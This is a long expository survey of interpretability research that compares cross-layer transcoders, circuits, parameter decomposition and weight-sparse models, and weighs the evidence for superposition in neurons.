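An explanation may be shorter because it omits something the model does. Ameisen and colleagues found a possible case in the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", where the next word should be "Denmark". The per-layer graph contained a path through seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer graph reduced to features in layer 1. But the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two concepts reinforced each other. The cross-layer graph did not show this interaction. If the interaction also occurs in the original model, the cross-layer graph gives the wrong mechanism.

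Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, explains why transcoders run this risk. A sparse autoencoder only redescribes activations, whereas a transcoder imitates a computation and can get the right result by a different method from the model's. Olah trained a transcoder to imitate a model that calculates the absolute value of each input number separately. When one set of numbers recurred often in the training data, the transcoder developed a feature for that set, although the model treated it like any other.

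Olah argues that matching the model's state after every layer limits such differences, just as two sorting programs with the same memory contents after every step are probably the same program. Cross-layer features weaken this constraint because they can compute a late layer's output directly from an early layer, although they still have to match every layer's output.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper listed at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, demonstrates the problem in a small network with a known mechanism. The network has four inputs, each +1 or −1, and determines whether a differs from b and c differs from d. Its first layer has four neurons:

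e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1, and otherwise both are 0. The same holds for c, d, g and h. The second layer then computes

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

which is 1 only if both pairs differ. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output perfectly without ever using a second-layer feature. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table, including one feature for each of the four input combinations that give a positive answer. A researcher reading this explanation would conclude that the network finds the answer in one step. Per-layer transcoders recovered both steps.

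The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. Suppose a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers. Concatenated into one vector, these have length √9 = 3, whereas nine separate features with one vector each have a total length of 9. Once a feature is strongly active, the tanh function makes its extra vectors add even less to the penalty. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by using early features to reproduce what the model computes in later layers.

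The LessWrong version of the study describes a search for signs of the same effect in real models. In GPT-2 Small, the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the contribution to the output came from features in the first two layers. The Gemma result is ambiguous, because a feature that the model really does carry forward from the first layer would also count as an early contribution.

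They also compared explanations of how Gemma 2 2B completes a passage from the MIT software licence with the word "sell". The per-layer graph combined features for selling with general features for lists of present-tense verbs, which were also active in unrelated text. The cross-layer graph had no counterpart to the verb features and suggested pure memorization. Steering the verb features changed "sell" to "selling", so they can affect the answer. However, nobody knows the model's true mechanism, and the researchers acknowledge that the cross-layer graph could be correct.

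Several facts count against drawing a general conclusion from these results. The toy network has only 16 possible inputs, and a lookup table may be impractical for a real language model. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath report the opposite pattern in cross-layer transcoders, where activity generally rises through the layers and falls sharply only in the last few. Olah's example shows that per-layer transcoders can also misrepresent a mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues found that the two kinds of transcoder predicted the direction of changes after an intervention about equally well.

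Still, the skipping problem limits what researchers can infer from a graph. The California swap is evidence that the model has a Texas step, because the researchers found that step and changed it. A step's absence from the graph is much weaker evidence that the model doesn't use it. Even the apparent shortcut from Dallas to Austin could in principle be a longer route that the transcoder compressed.

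### Refinements and tools

One proposed remedy is to measure the length of each of a feature's output vectors separately and add them up, as the original crosscoder did, so that writing to nine layers adds nine units to the penalty instead of three. A commenter on the LessWrong post who tried this on Qwen 3 saw little change in how activity was spread over the layers. Another remedy is to let features write only to the next few layers, which would also reduce the compute needed for training but would split up features that really persist for longer.

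Olah tested a third approach, which also penalizes differences in how the transcoder and the MLP respond to small input changes. This removed the memorized feature from the absolute-value example. Olah cautions that matching these responses perfectly may be undesirable in real models, because superposition could add responses that have no role in the computation.

The graph also does not explain attention patterns. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model can predict "Sally" by attending to the word that followed "Aunt" earlier. Because attention is frozen, the graph traces the answer back to the earlier "Sally" but does not show why the model attended to it. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds the results to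 the graph.

Researchers outside Anthropic can now use these methods on open models. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* provides ready-made crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders, and Tsui, Talreja and colleagues (2026), in *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders*, apply the method to protein sequence models. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, released software for training cross-layer transcoders and building graphs from them. They trained about a million features for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100 processors, and report replacement scores of about 0.8 on that model and GPT-2. Their software still freezes attention. When they trained directly for the replacement score instead of for low reconstruction error, the results were unstable and noisy.

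## The case for circuits and weight components

Researchers who favour circuits hold that a unit's meaning depends entirely on its inputs and on how later components use its output. Suppose that two neurons are both active on the word "an". One promotes words that begin with a vowel, and the other gives later layers the information that the phrase is singular. The passages that activate them most would look the same, and only their connections would distinguish them. In this view, researchers should explain the mechanism, and a unit is one part of it. The modes that Tigges and colleagues found in single neurons are based on the same idea.

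### Three claims and a curve detector

The circuits programme began with an essay in Distill by a team at OpenAI. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, made three claims, which they called speculative:

- Features are the fundamental units of neural networks, and they correspond to directions.
- Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study rigorously.
- Similar features and circuits form in different models and tasks.

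The first claim is that features are the basic unit. Circuits explain how a network computes them. In practice, most of the features the team studied were single neurons in InceptionV1. Cammarata, who now defends neurons as units, was a co-author.

The best-known example is a family of neurons that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. In a convolutional network, the weights from one channel to another form a small grid, with one weight for each relative position. The positive weights from an earlier, cruder curve detector to a later one with the same orientation lie along a curve. The later neuron therefore adds up evidence for short stretches of curve at the places where a longer curve would pass. Earlier detectors with the opposite orientation suppress it through negative weights. Researchers also set the weights by hand to follow this pattern,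 and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals.

This role is read from the weights, so it doesn't depend on a sample of photographs as a list of top examples does. However, interpreting the weights requires knowing what the earlier neurons do, and those depend on still earlier ones. The chain is short for curve detectors because they are close to the pixels. It is harder to follow deeper in a network, and the same essay described a car detector whose output the next layer spreads over neurons for dogs.

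### A circuit for indirect objects

The standard example from language concerns sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 Small completes with "Mary". In 2022 Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block. The main steps are:

1. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice.
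2. Others use this to turn the attention of later heads away from "John".
3. The last heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, count this among the first behaviours to be almost fully reverse-engineered. An account based only on neurons would miss the role of attention heads, since attention blocks have no neurons. But the team had to choose a sentence pattern in advance and then search for the heads behind it. A list of such circuits, however long, would not explain the whole model.

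### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition aims to find a network's mechanisms without first choosing a behaviour to explain. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) assume that a network doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input. If a model stores the fact that the sky is blue in some part of its weights, perhaps across many neurons and layers, removing that part should matter only when the model needs the fact.

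They therefore write the weights as a sum of components, each of which is a full set of weights for the network, and train the components to meet three conditions:

- The components add up to the original weights.
- As few of them as possible are enough to reproduce the output on any one input.
- Each is as simple as possible, which in practice means that it spans few layers and few directions.

A small example shows what this can recover. Suppose a network squeezes three inputs into two dimensions with the matrix

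W = [1, −0.6, −0.6; 0, 0.8, −0.8]

whose columns are (1, 0), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8). If only the first input is active, with strength 3, the result is (3, 0), and the other two columns could be zero without changing it. If only the second is active, with strength 5, the result is (−3, 4), and only the second column matters. When inputs are usually active one at a time, the natural components are the three columns. Standard methods such as singular value decomposition cannot find them, because they return at most two components for a matrix with two rows.

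To train their components, Braun and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each one contributed to the network's output, then kept only the top few and trained those to reproduce the output on their own. On a toy network that stored 40 features in 10 dimensions, the components pointed in almost exactly the right directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996, but were about 6% too short. A second network had to compute 100 simple functions with 50 neurons, too few for each function to have its own. The method still found a component for each function, and did so again when the 50 neurons were split between two layers.

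The method was too expensive for real models, because every component was as large as the network itself. It was also sensitive to the number of components kept, which nobody knows in advance. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the components with smaller pieces of single weight matrices:

W ≈ u_1 v_1ᵀ + u_2 v_2ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ

Each piece is a rank-one matrix that takes the component of the incoming activations along one direction, v, and outputs that amount of another direction, u. There can be more pieces than the original weight matrix has rows or columns. A neuron's output weights also form such a piece, with v selecting that neuron alone, so splitting an MLP's output matrix by neuron is one possible decomposition. The training method optimizes for a decomposition that needs fewer pieces per input.

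This version recovered the toy mechanisms more accurately and handled a three-layer network on which the first method had failed. It also contradicted part of the earlier result. In the network with 50 neurons and 100 functions, the first method had split the output matrix into about 100 components, one per function, while the second found a single mechanism that used the whole matrix on every input. The researchers think the new answer is right and attribute the old one to a poorly chosen number of active components. They had been unsure of the right answer for this matrix even though they had built the task themselves. A decomposition can therefore look convincing and still be wrong, and in a language model there is no known answer to check it against.

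### Why the unused pieces must be removable in any combination

The current version comes from Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. It works as follows:

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, plus a small remainder that the network should never need.
2. Train a second network to estimate the importance g of each piece at each token, from 0 to 1.
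3. Multiply each piece by a number m between g and 1. A piece with g = 1 stays as it is, while one with g = 0 can take any strength from full to nothing.
4. Run the original network with these altered weights and compare its predictions with the normal ones.
5. Adjust the pieces and the importance estimates to reduce the difference, while penalizing high importance and pieces that are important too often.

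In step 3, the team chose some values of m at random and others by searching for the combination that did the most damage. This adversarial search is the main change from the 2025 method.

Testing many combinations of removals is much stricter than removing all the unimportant pieces at once. Suppose one piece adds 5 to a token's score and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so both would seem unimportant if they were only removed together. Testing combinations also covers removing one without the other, which changes the score by 5 and shows that both are important.

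The stricter test also rules out a trivial solution that works as a lookup table, in which every training example has its own component that reproduces the right output and is inactive on all other examples. This solution fails because the test lets the supposedly inactive components switch on in any combination, and they then interfere with the output. This gives the method some protection against feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary breaks a broad feature into narrower ones. When the team varied the number of available components from half to four times the standard setting, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In transcoders, the number in use rose roughly in line with the size of the dictionary.

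### How far parameter decomposition has scaled

The largest model in the 2026 paper has four layers and 67 million parameters, less than a hundredth the size of Llama-3.1-8B. The team split the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 pieces, about 10,000 of which ended up in use. Processing a token took 205 of them on average. The table gives the model's loss when different sets of pieces are kept, and the share of the original training compute that had been used when the model first reached that loss.

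| Weights used | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

A short explanation therefore loses a lot of what the model learned. The pieces are also only partly robust to the adversarial search. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage with KL divergence, which is 0 when predictions are identical and grows as they differ. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 40 after 320 steps, so some combination of "unimportant" pieces can ruin the prediction.

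Weight components gave a lower loss than transcoders for the same number of active units when each method used its standard training objective, but this advantage disappeared when the objectives matched. A language model that had to spot the odd one out among a unit's examples did about equally well with both methods, once the team ignored components of very low importance. So the case for weight components doesn't depend on their being easier to interpret.

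The case for weight components rests mainly on what they can describe. Attribution graphs usually hold attention patterns fixed, whereas parameter decomposition treats attention weights like any others. In one model's second layer, researchers found a query component and a key component, each spread across several heads, that together direct attention to recent tokens. Removing the query component sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other query components had little effect. A researcher analysing the model head by head would have found the same behaviour in several heads and might have counted it several times.

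The team also traced how the model predicts "her" after "The princess lost". The model gives "her" a probability of 0.586, and six pieces were enough to raise this to 0.895. They formed a circuit with two paths. One carried the information that a princess is female to the next token, and the other used the verb "lost" to promote a pronoun. But when the adversarial search could vary all the other pieces, the probability fell below 0.0005. A circuit that the team had selected to withstand such changes needed 150 pieces, and even then the probability fell to 0.443. The small circuit is enough to produce the answer, but it omits the pieces that suppress competing answers. Many published circuits may have the same problem, since researchers often find them by the easier test.

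Even the six pieces were not all simple. One responded to both women's names and scientific text. Elsewhere in the model, some pieces seemed to do two unrelated jobs depending on the sign of their input, much as a gated neuron can.

Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by hand, changing the output direction of one piece that was active at the start of emoticons so that the model completed them with the letter "o". The edit worked, but the team had picked an unusually favourable case, and standard fine-tuning on 947 examples had the same effect with fewer side effects.

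### Training networks with few connections

Another option is to train a network whose circuits are small to begin with. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with language models trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, and they gradually reduced the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with few connections can't easily take part in many unrelated computations.

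The team wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each one, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still do the task with every other node fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss.

One circuit, with 12 nodes and nine connections, closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron in the first MLP is active on any opening quote, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening quote and copies the second to the end of the string. This explanation is complete enough to check by hand, which is rare for explanations of language models.

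Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It marks each opening bracket and averages the marks over the preceding text to estimate how deeply the list is nested. Two brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. But two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the circuit should treat a long nested list as flat. The team predicted this mistake from the circuit and then found it in the full model. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, which is some evidence that they use a related mechanism.

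Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they do not expect sparse models ever to match the best ordinary ones. They also trained sparse models alongside an existing ordinary model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. Changing the quote-type signal in the sparse model then changed the ordinary model's choice of quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on colons in code.

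If most of a network's weights are zero, a single remaining weight might be a usable unit of explanation. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed one MLP weight at a time and recorded where the predictions changed. A language model then wrote up to 100 rules for where the weight matters, as short computer programs. To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, then only elsewhere. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010. If restoring it where the rule applies reduces that increase to 0.002, the rule accounts for 80% of the effect. If restoring it only elsewhere reduces the increase to 0.009, 10% of the effect lies outside the rule. A rule passed if it accounted for at least 75% of the effect, at most 25% lay outside it, and it applied to no more than half of the text.

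In a sparse model from Gao and colleagues, 15% of the nonzero weights had a short rule that passed reliably on new text, as did 9.6% in another sparse model. In two ordinary models, 1.5% and 0.4% did. Sparse training helps, but most nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no such rule. For ordinary models, the result supports the premise of parameter decomposition that single weights are the wrong units.

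### Whether circuits are consistent and specific

If a circuit is the unit that explains a task, roughly the same circuit should appear on every example of that task, and different circuits should appear on other tasks. Li and Subramani tested both predictions in five language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, using six tasks that included addition, logic, science questions and indirect objects.

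For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated how much each unit contributed to the answer and took the top 10% of units as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the units that appeared in at least half of these circuits. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the units and once with MLP neurons, using two estimation methods. The table gives the result for each method.

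| Measure | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6%, 78.4% | 3.9%, 4.5% |
| Extra loss of accuracy from removing a task's own circuit rather than another task's | 0.7, 5.4 points | 29.4, 26.8 points |

Circuits made of heads and blocks were consistent but barely specific, since removing the circuit for one task damaged the other tasks about as much. Circuits made of neurons were specific but inconsistent, and sparse autoencoder features, tested in one model, behaved much like neurons.

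Some of this follows from the size of the units. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so removing a whole block is likely to harm almost any task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 units common to all six circuits were MLP blocks. By contrast, the top 10% of neurons is more than 20,000 per example, and many may contribute so little that their ranking is mostly noise. Consistency stayed low in smaller circuits, but even the smallest, at 1%, contained more than 2,000 neurons.

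The circuits also depended on the method used to find them. For the same task, the two methods' circuits of heads and blocks had an average overlap of only 0.23, where 1 means identical. One of the methods gave circuits for *different* tasks that had an overlap of 0.56. A circuit found with a single method is therefore weak evidence about which parts a model uses. Removing the neuron circuit for indirect objects had no effect on accuracy, which fits Wang and colleagues' finding that attention heads perform this task.

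### Searching for groups of neurons that recur

Shilov and colleagues, whose group of six neurons for vowels after "an" is a small circuit, started from 10 million prompts rather than from specific tasks. They ran the prompts through Llama-3.1-8B and estimated each neuron's influence on the next token from its activation and gradient. In each layer, they kept the five most influential neurons. They then linked neurons that appeared together more often than their separate frequencies would predict, and used a clustering algorithm to divide the resulting network into groups.

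A group of neurons had to pass three tests on new prompts. Removing the group had to change the prediction substantially. Removing nearly all the MLP neurons in the same layers also had to change it substantially. Keeping only the group in those layers, plus a few neurons that are almost always active, had to leave the prediction nearly intact. Removing the six-neuron "an" group gave a median KL divergence of 4.99. Keeping only those six neurons and four of the almost always active ones, out of 86,016 in the six layers, gave 0.053.

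If one member of this group is removed, the others can compensate, even for the loss of a neuron in layer 14 that can produce most of the group's effect alone. A group that copies names from earlier in the text was more fragile. Removing one of its members raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

Some group passed the tests on 10.3% of prompts, compared with 3% for random groups, so the gain over chance is smaller than the 10.3% figure suggests. Only 3.3% of prompts had a group that accounted for 12 or more layers. Most groups had simple functions, with 42% promoting common phrases and 20% suppressing particular tokens. Only 4% handled retrieval and computation. The search examined only the last token of each prompt, so it could not find circuits that move information between tokens, such as the one for indirect objects.

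These results help explain why neuron circuits looked inconsistent in the other study. "Addition" and "science questions" are human categories, and each may involve many narrower behaviours that vary from example to example. If neurons can also substitute for one another, different neurons may rank highest in two examples of the same behaviour. Recurring circuits of neurons exist, but they may not correspond to the tasks that people name.

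### A circuit still needs nodes

The main objection to treating circuits as the basic unit is that researchers still have to choose what to build them from, and the choice can change the findings. Li and Subramani got opposite results for the same tasks when they changed the nodes.

One reply is parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into components. Braun and colleagues describe the components as "steps in the neural network's algorithm" rather than representations of the input. Each component is a piece of mechanism, and a feature is whatever property of the input causes the network to use it. Researchers do not have to pick the nodes first. They also do not have to replace the network with a different kind of model, as they would with a transcoder, because any combination of components is a set of weights that the original network could have. The method also fits Bushnaq's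 elephant example, because one component can read the "elephant" direction and another the "size" direction without the two competing to reconstruct the same activations.

The reply removes one choice but introduces others. Researchers choose to make the pieces rank-one matrices within single layers, and they decide how heavily to penalize the use of these pieces and how to group them into larger components. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general measure of a component's simplicity and have not settled how much adversarial robustness to demand. The approach also still involves directions, since every rank-one piece reads from one direction and writes to another.

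Until researchers can describe how weight components interact inside an MLP, an explanation built from them still relies on neurons. The components that read the residual stream can affect those that write to it only through the neurons' nonlinearity. The team's graphs record how strongly one component influenced another on a given prompt, but not the rule that connects them, so nobody can calculate the output from the graph alone. Early results suggest that these interactions are simpler than they might have been.

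## Whether superposition makes neurons unreadable

Superposition has been the standard explanation for polysemantic neurons since 2022. The argument has four steps:

1. A network predicts better if it keeps track of more features than it has neurons.
2. Most features are rarely active, so any two of them are seldom active together.
3. Overlapping directions therefore cost little, because the features that use them seldom interfere.
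4. When a layer has more features than neurons, some neurons have to serve several features, which need not be related.

The first two steps are plausible for language. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) notes that language models contain information about people with only a modest public presence, including several of its authors, who presumably come up in fewer than one in a million tokens. If the features for two such people are independent, they occur together in fewer than one in a trillion tokens.

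Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, supports the third step. If at most k out of N features are active at once, the number of dimensions needed to recover them is roughly proportional to k ln(N/k). For 100 active features out of a million, this expression is about 920, so a few thousand dimensions could be enough.

Superposition is therefore possible and could be useful. Whether training produces it, and whether it occurs among MLP neurons in particular, are separate questions.

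### A network small enough to inspect

Elhage and colleagues tested the idea on a network whose features they had chosen themselves. Its input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the input into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

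x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W is the direction for feature i, and the same matrix, transposed, reads the features back. Training minimizes the average of

L = I_1(x_1 − x′_1)² + I_2(x_2 − x′_2)² + … + I_n(x_n − x′_n)²

where the importance I_i sets the cost of an error in feature i.

Without the ReLU, the best the network can do is store the m most important features and drop the rest, much as principal component analysis would. With the ReLU, the number of features it stores depends on how sparse they are. One network had 20 features and five dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was always active, the network stored only the five most important. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them in overlapping directions, at first by placing two features in exactly opposite directions.

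The trade-off is easy to calculate for two features in one dimension. Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is active, and let the features have importance 1 and I, with I no greater than 1. If the network stores only the first feature and always guesses the average for the second, its expected loss is

I(p/3 − p²/4)

If it stores the features in opposite directions, W = [1, −1], it makes no error unless both are active. Both readings are then too low by the smaller of the two values, and the expected loss is

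p²(1 + I)/6

Sharing the dimension is better when p < 4I/(2 + 5I). If the features are equally important, each must be active less than 57% of the time. If the second feature is a tenth as important, the limit falls to 16%. Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this size and found that the change from one solution to another was abrupt. They compare it to a phase change in physics.

### Three features in two dimensions

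If three features are equally important and equally sparse, the best way to fit them into two dimensions is at 120 degrees to one another:

w_1 = (1, 0), w_2 = (−0.5, 0.87), w_3 = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two of these directions is −0.5. With no bias, the network gives the following readings.

| Active features | h | Readings before ReLU | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
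| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, all the interference is negative, and the ReLU removes it. When two are active, they partly cancel, and the network outputs only 0.5 for each. When all three are active, their vectors add up to zero, so the network can't recover any of them. But if each feature is independently active 1% of the time, only about 1% of the inputs with any active feature have more than one.

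Suppose that the two coordinates of h are neurons. They respond to the features like this:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Second neuron | 0 | 0.87 | −0.87 |

The first neuron responds to all three features, and the second responds to two of them with opposite signs. A researcher who looked only at positive activations would mistake the first neuron for a detector of feature 1 alone. An activation of −0.5 in that neuron could mean feature 2 or feature 3, and only the second neuron distinguishes them.

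However, these coordinates are not strictly neurons, because the network applies no nonlinearity to h. Rotating h would leave the network's behaviour unchanged, although no rotation could give each of the three features its own coordinate. If the network applied a ReLU to h, feature 3 would become (0, 0) and be lost. An arrangement of features that works in the residual stream may therefore fail in ReLU neurons. Gated neurons have less of this problem because their activations can be negative.

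Elhage and colleagues also trained a version with a ReLU on the hidden layer, in which features tended to line up with neurons. Many neurons represented a single feature when features were dense, and more neurons represented several as features became sparser. Some networks contained both kinds of neuron, so superposition did not make every neuron unreadable even in the theory's original demonstration.

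### Storing features and computing with them

The first toy model only stores features and reads them back, whereas MLP neurons compute new ones. To find out whether a network can also compute in superposition, Elhage and colleagues trained one to calculate absolute values. The standard method takes two neurons for each number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

At two neurons per number, 40 neurons are enough to compute the absolute values of 20 numbers. The team gave the network 100 numbers, and when the inputs were sparse, it approximated the absolute values of more numbers than it had neurons.

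One of its methods was to use a single neuron for two numbers, with unequal weights. In a simplified example, a neuron has activation ReLU(2x_1 − ½x_2) and adds half its activation to output 1 and twice its activation to output 2. If x_1 = 0 and x_2 = −1, the activation is 0.5. Output 2 correctly receives 1, and output 1 receives an error of only 0.25. If x_1 = 1 and x_2 = 0, the activation is 2. Output 1 correctly receives 1, but output 2 receives 4 when it should receive nothing. A second neuron corrects this by strongly inhibiting output 2 in that case, and a final ReLU turns any negative result into zero.

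Many neurons in these networks had one primary feature with a large weight and some secondary features with small weights. Nearly all of a neuron's strongest activations came from its primary feature, while its weaker activations came from a mix of features. The recent evidence from language models does not rule out this form of superposition, because Cammarata's audit and the tests by Tigges and colleagues concentrated on strong activations, where such neurons can look clean.

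Another toy model seemed to be a more impressive case of computing in superposition. It was the network from Braun and colleagues' work on parameter decomposition that had to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. It achieved a lower loss than a network that computed 50 of the functions and ignored the rest. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced this advantage to an accident of the set-up. Noise in the residual stream mixed the inputs, so that the network was in effect learning

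ReLU(x) + Mx

where M is an unintended mixing matrix. The advantage grew with the size of M and disappeared when the team removed it. The neurons' directions were also concentrated in the 50 dimensions where M was strongest. The network had apparently gained by approximating the mixture, not by computing extra functions.

This removes one of the examples researchers had relied on, though it does not overturn the absolute-value result, which came from a different network. Beating a baseline of one function per neuron is no longer, by itself, good evidence of computation in superposition.

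### Claims that researchers often run together

Some of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "superposition". Klindt and colleagues start from Smolensky's definition, in which the representation of two things together is the sum of their separate representations. For example, subtracting "ball" from "pink ball" and adding "elephant" gives approximately "pink elephant". A network with a separate neuron for every feature could also have this property, so the property is evidence that features are directions, but not that there are more features than neurons.

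A neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and only two features, with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). Both neurons respond to both features, even though each feature could have its own neuron, and a rotation separates the features exactly. Under Klindt and colleagues' theory, networks trained to classify recover the underlying variables only up to a linear transformation, which can mix them across neurons. The nonlinearity biases training against such mixtures but doesn't rule them out.

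Other neurons may only look polysemantic because they compute an intermediate step. A network can multiply two numbers using the identity

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4

A neuron that helps compute the first square responds to the sum of x and y, so it responds when either is large. Someone testing x and y one at a time might wrongly conclude that it has two unrelated functions.

Where superposition occurs also matters. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects it in the residual stream of a typical well-trained transformer but not among its MLP neurons. The stream has a much greater need for compression. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, each of the 32 layers has 14,336 neurons, and all of these roughly 459,000 neurons write to a stream with only 4,096 dimensions. Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference,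 and that correcting the errors would probably not be worth the resources required. The extra neuron in the absolute-value network is an example of such a resource.

Linsefors's other reason is that Bushnaq and colleagues, using parameter decomposition, found fewer active components in the MLP weights than there were MLP neurons. If neurons were computing many more things than there are neurons, one might expect more components instead. This evidence is relevant, but it comes from one small model and a method that penalizes using many components.

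If Linsefors is right, that leaves the question of how a model can store more facts than it has neurons. The model may represent each fact with a combination of neurons. There are 161,700 ways to choose three neurons from 100, so a model could distinguish many facts even if every neuron stood for one thing. Shone and Dunlap's finding that facts are spread over neurons for related concepts is consistent with this.

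Even if researchers could read every neuron, superposition in the residual stream would still cause them trouble. The direct connection from an earlier neuron to a later one depends on the dot product of the earlier neuron's output vector and the later one's input vector. In 4,096 dimensions, two random vectors of length 1 typically have a dot product of about ±0.016. But if all 14,336 neurons of an earlier layer were active with strength 1, their accidental contributions would typically add up to about ±1.9.

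*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) defines interference weights as connections through the residual stream that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. A large weight may link two units that are never active together on real text, and so suggest a function that does not exist. The team had earlier found many unused connections between learned features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To examine the problem directly, they trained a one-layer transformer and scored each connection by how much it affected the output and whether the effect was helpful.

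Turner and colleagues also hold the standard view that the neurons themselves are polysemantic, which Linsefors's position doesn't require. Turner and colleagues' concern about connections would remain even if that view were wrong.

### The car and the dogs

The original evidence for superposition in a real network was a circuit in InceptionV1 that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019 and published in *Zoom In*. One layer contained a clear car detector. Its output went to neurons in the next layer that mainly responded to dogs.

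They concluded that the network was storing "car" as a pattern across the dog neurons, from which a later layer could recover it. To use invented numbers, suppose a picture of a car adds 0.3 to each of ten dog neurons, while a picture of a particular dog adds 1 to one of them. A later neuron that sums all ten receives 3 from the car and 1 from the dog, so a threshold of 2 would distinguish them.

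This explanation requires a later neuron that reads the combination. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata now reports that there isn't one and attributes the connections to ordinary generalization and composition. The circuit was the only one of its type that the two researchers showed, and Cammarata knows of no other published example.

According to a report on the news site newsroomamerica.com (2026), Cammarata has also come to believe that the neuron that activates for cat faces and the fronts of cars is responding to a V shape common to both. If so, it should respond to V shapes on other objects too, but not to cats or cars without the shape.

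The case for superposition is weaker without its best-known example, especially since one of the people who found the example has withdrawn the interpretation. Such a circuit could still exist, however. A search for later neurons that use the pattern can miss one that combines it with other information or is several layers away.

### What happened when Cammarata retrained the network

Almost no neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with architectural improvements that the field had since adopted to help deep layers learn, keeping the number of parameters and the training data the same. In the new versions, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

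This is a good test because, under the superposition argument, a shortage of neurons forces unrelated things to share them. If the network's capacity and training images were unchanged, that should still have happened. Cammarata instead blames architectural problems that caused the later layers to "overflow", and weak interpretability tools that made the result look worse than it was.

Another point against superposition here is that Cammarata's networks became readable through changes meant to improve learning. Elhage and colleagues eliminated superposition in toy models by penalizing hidden activations, but this raised the loss, and they expected a large drop in performance in real models.

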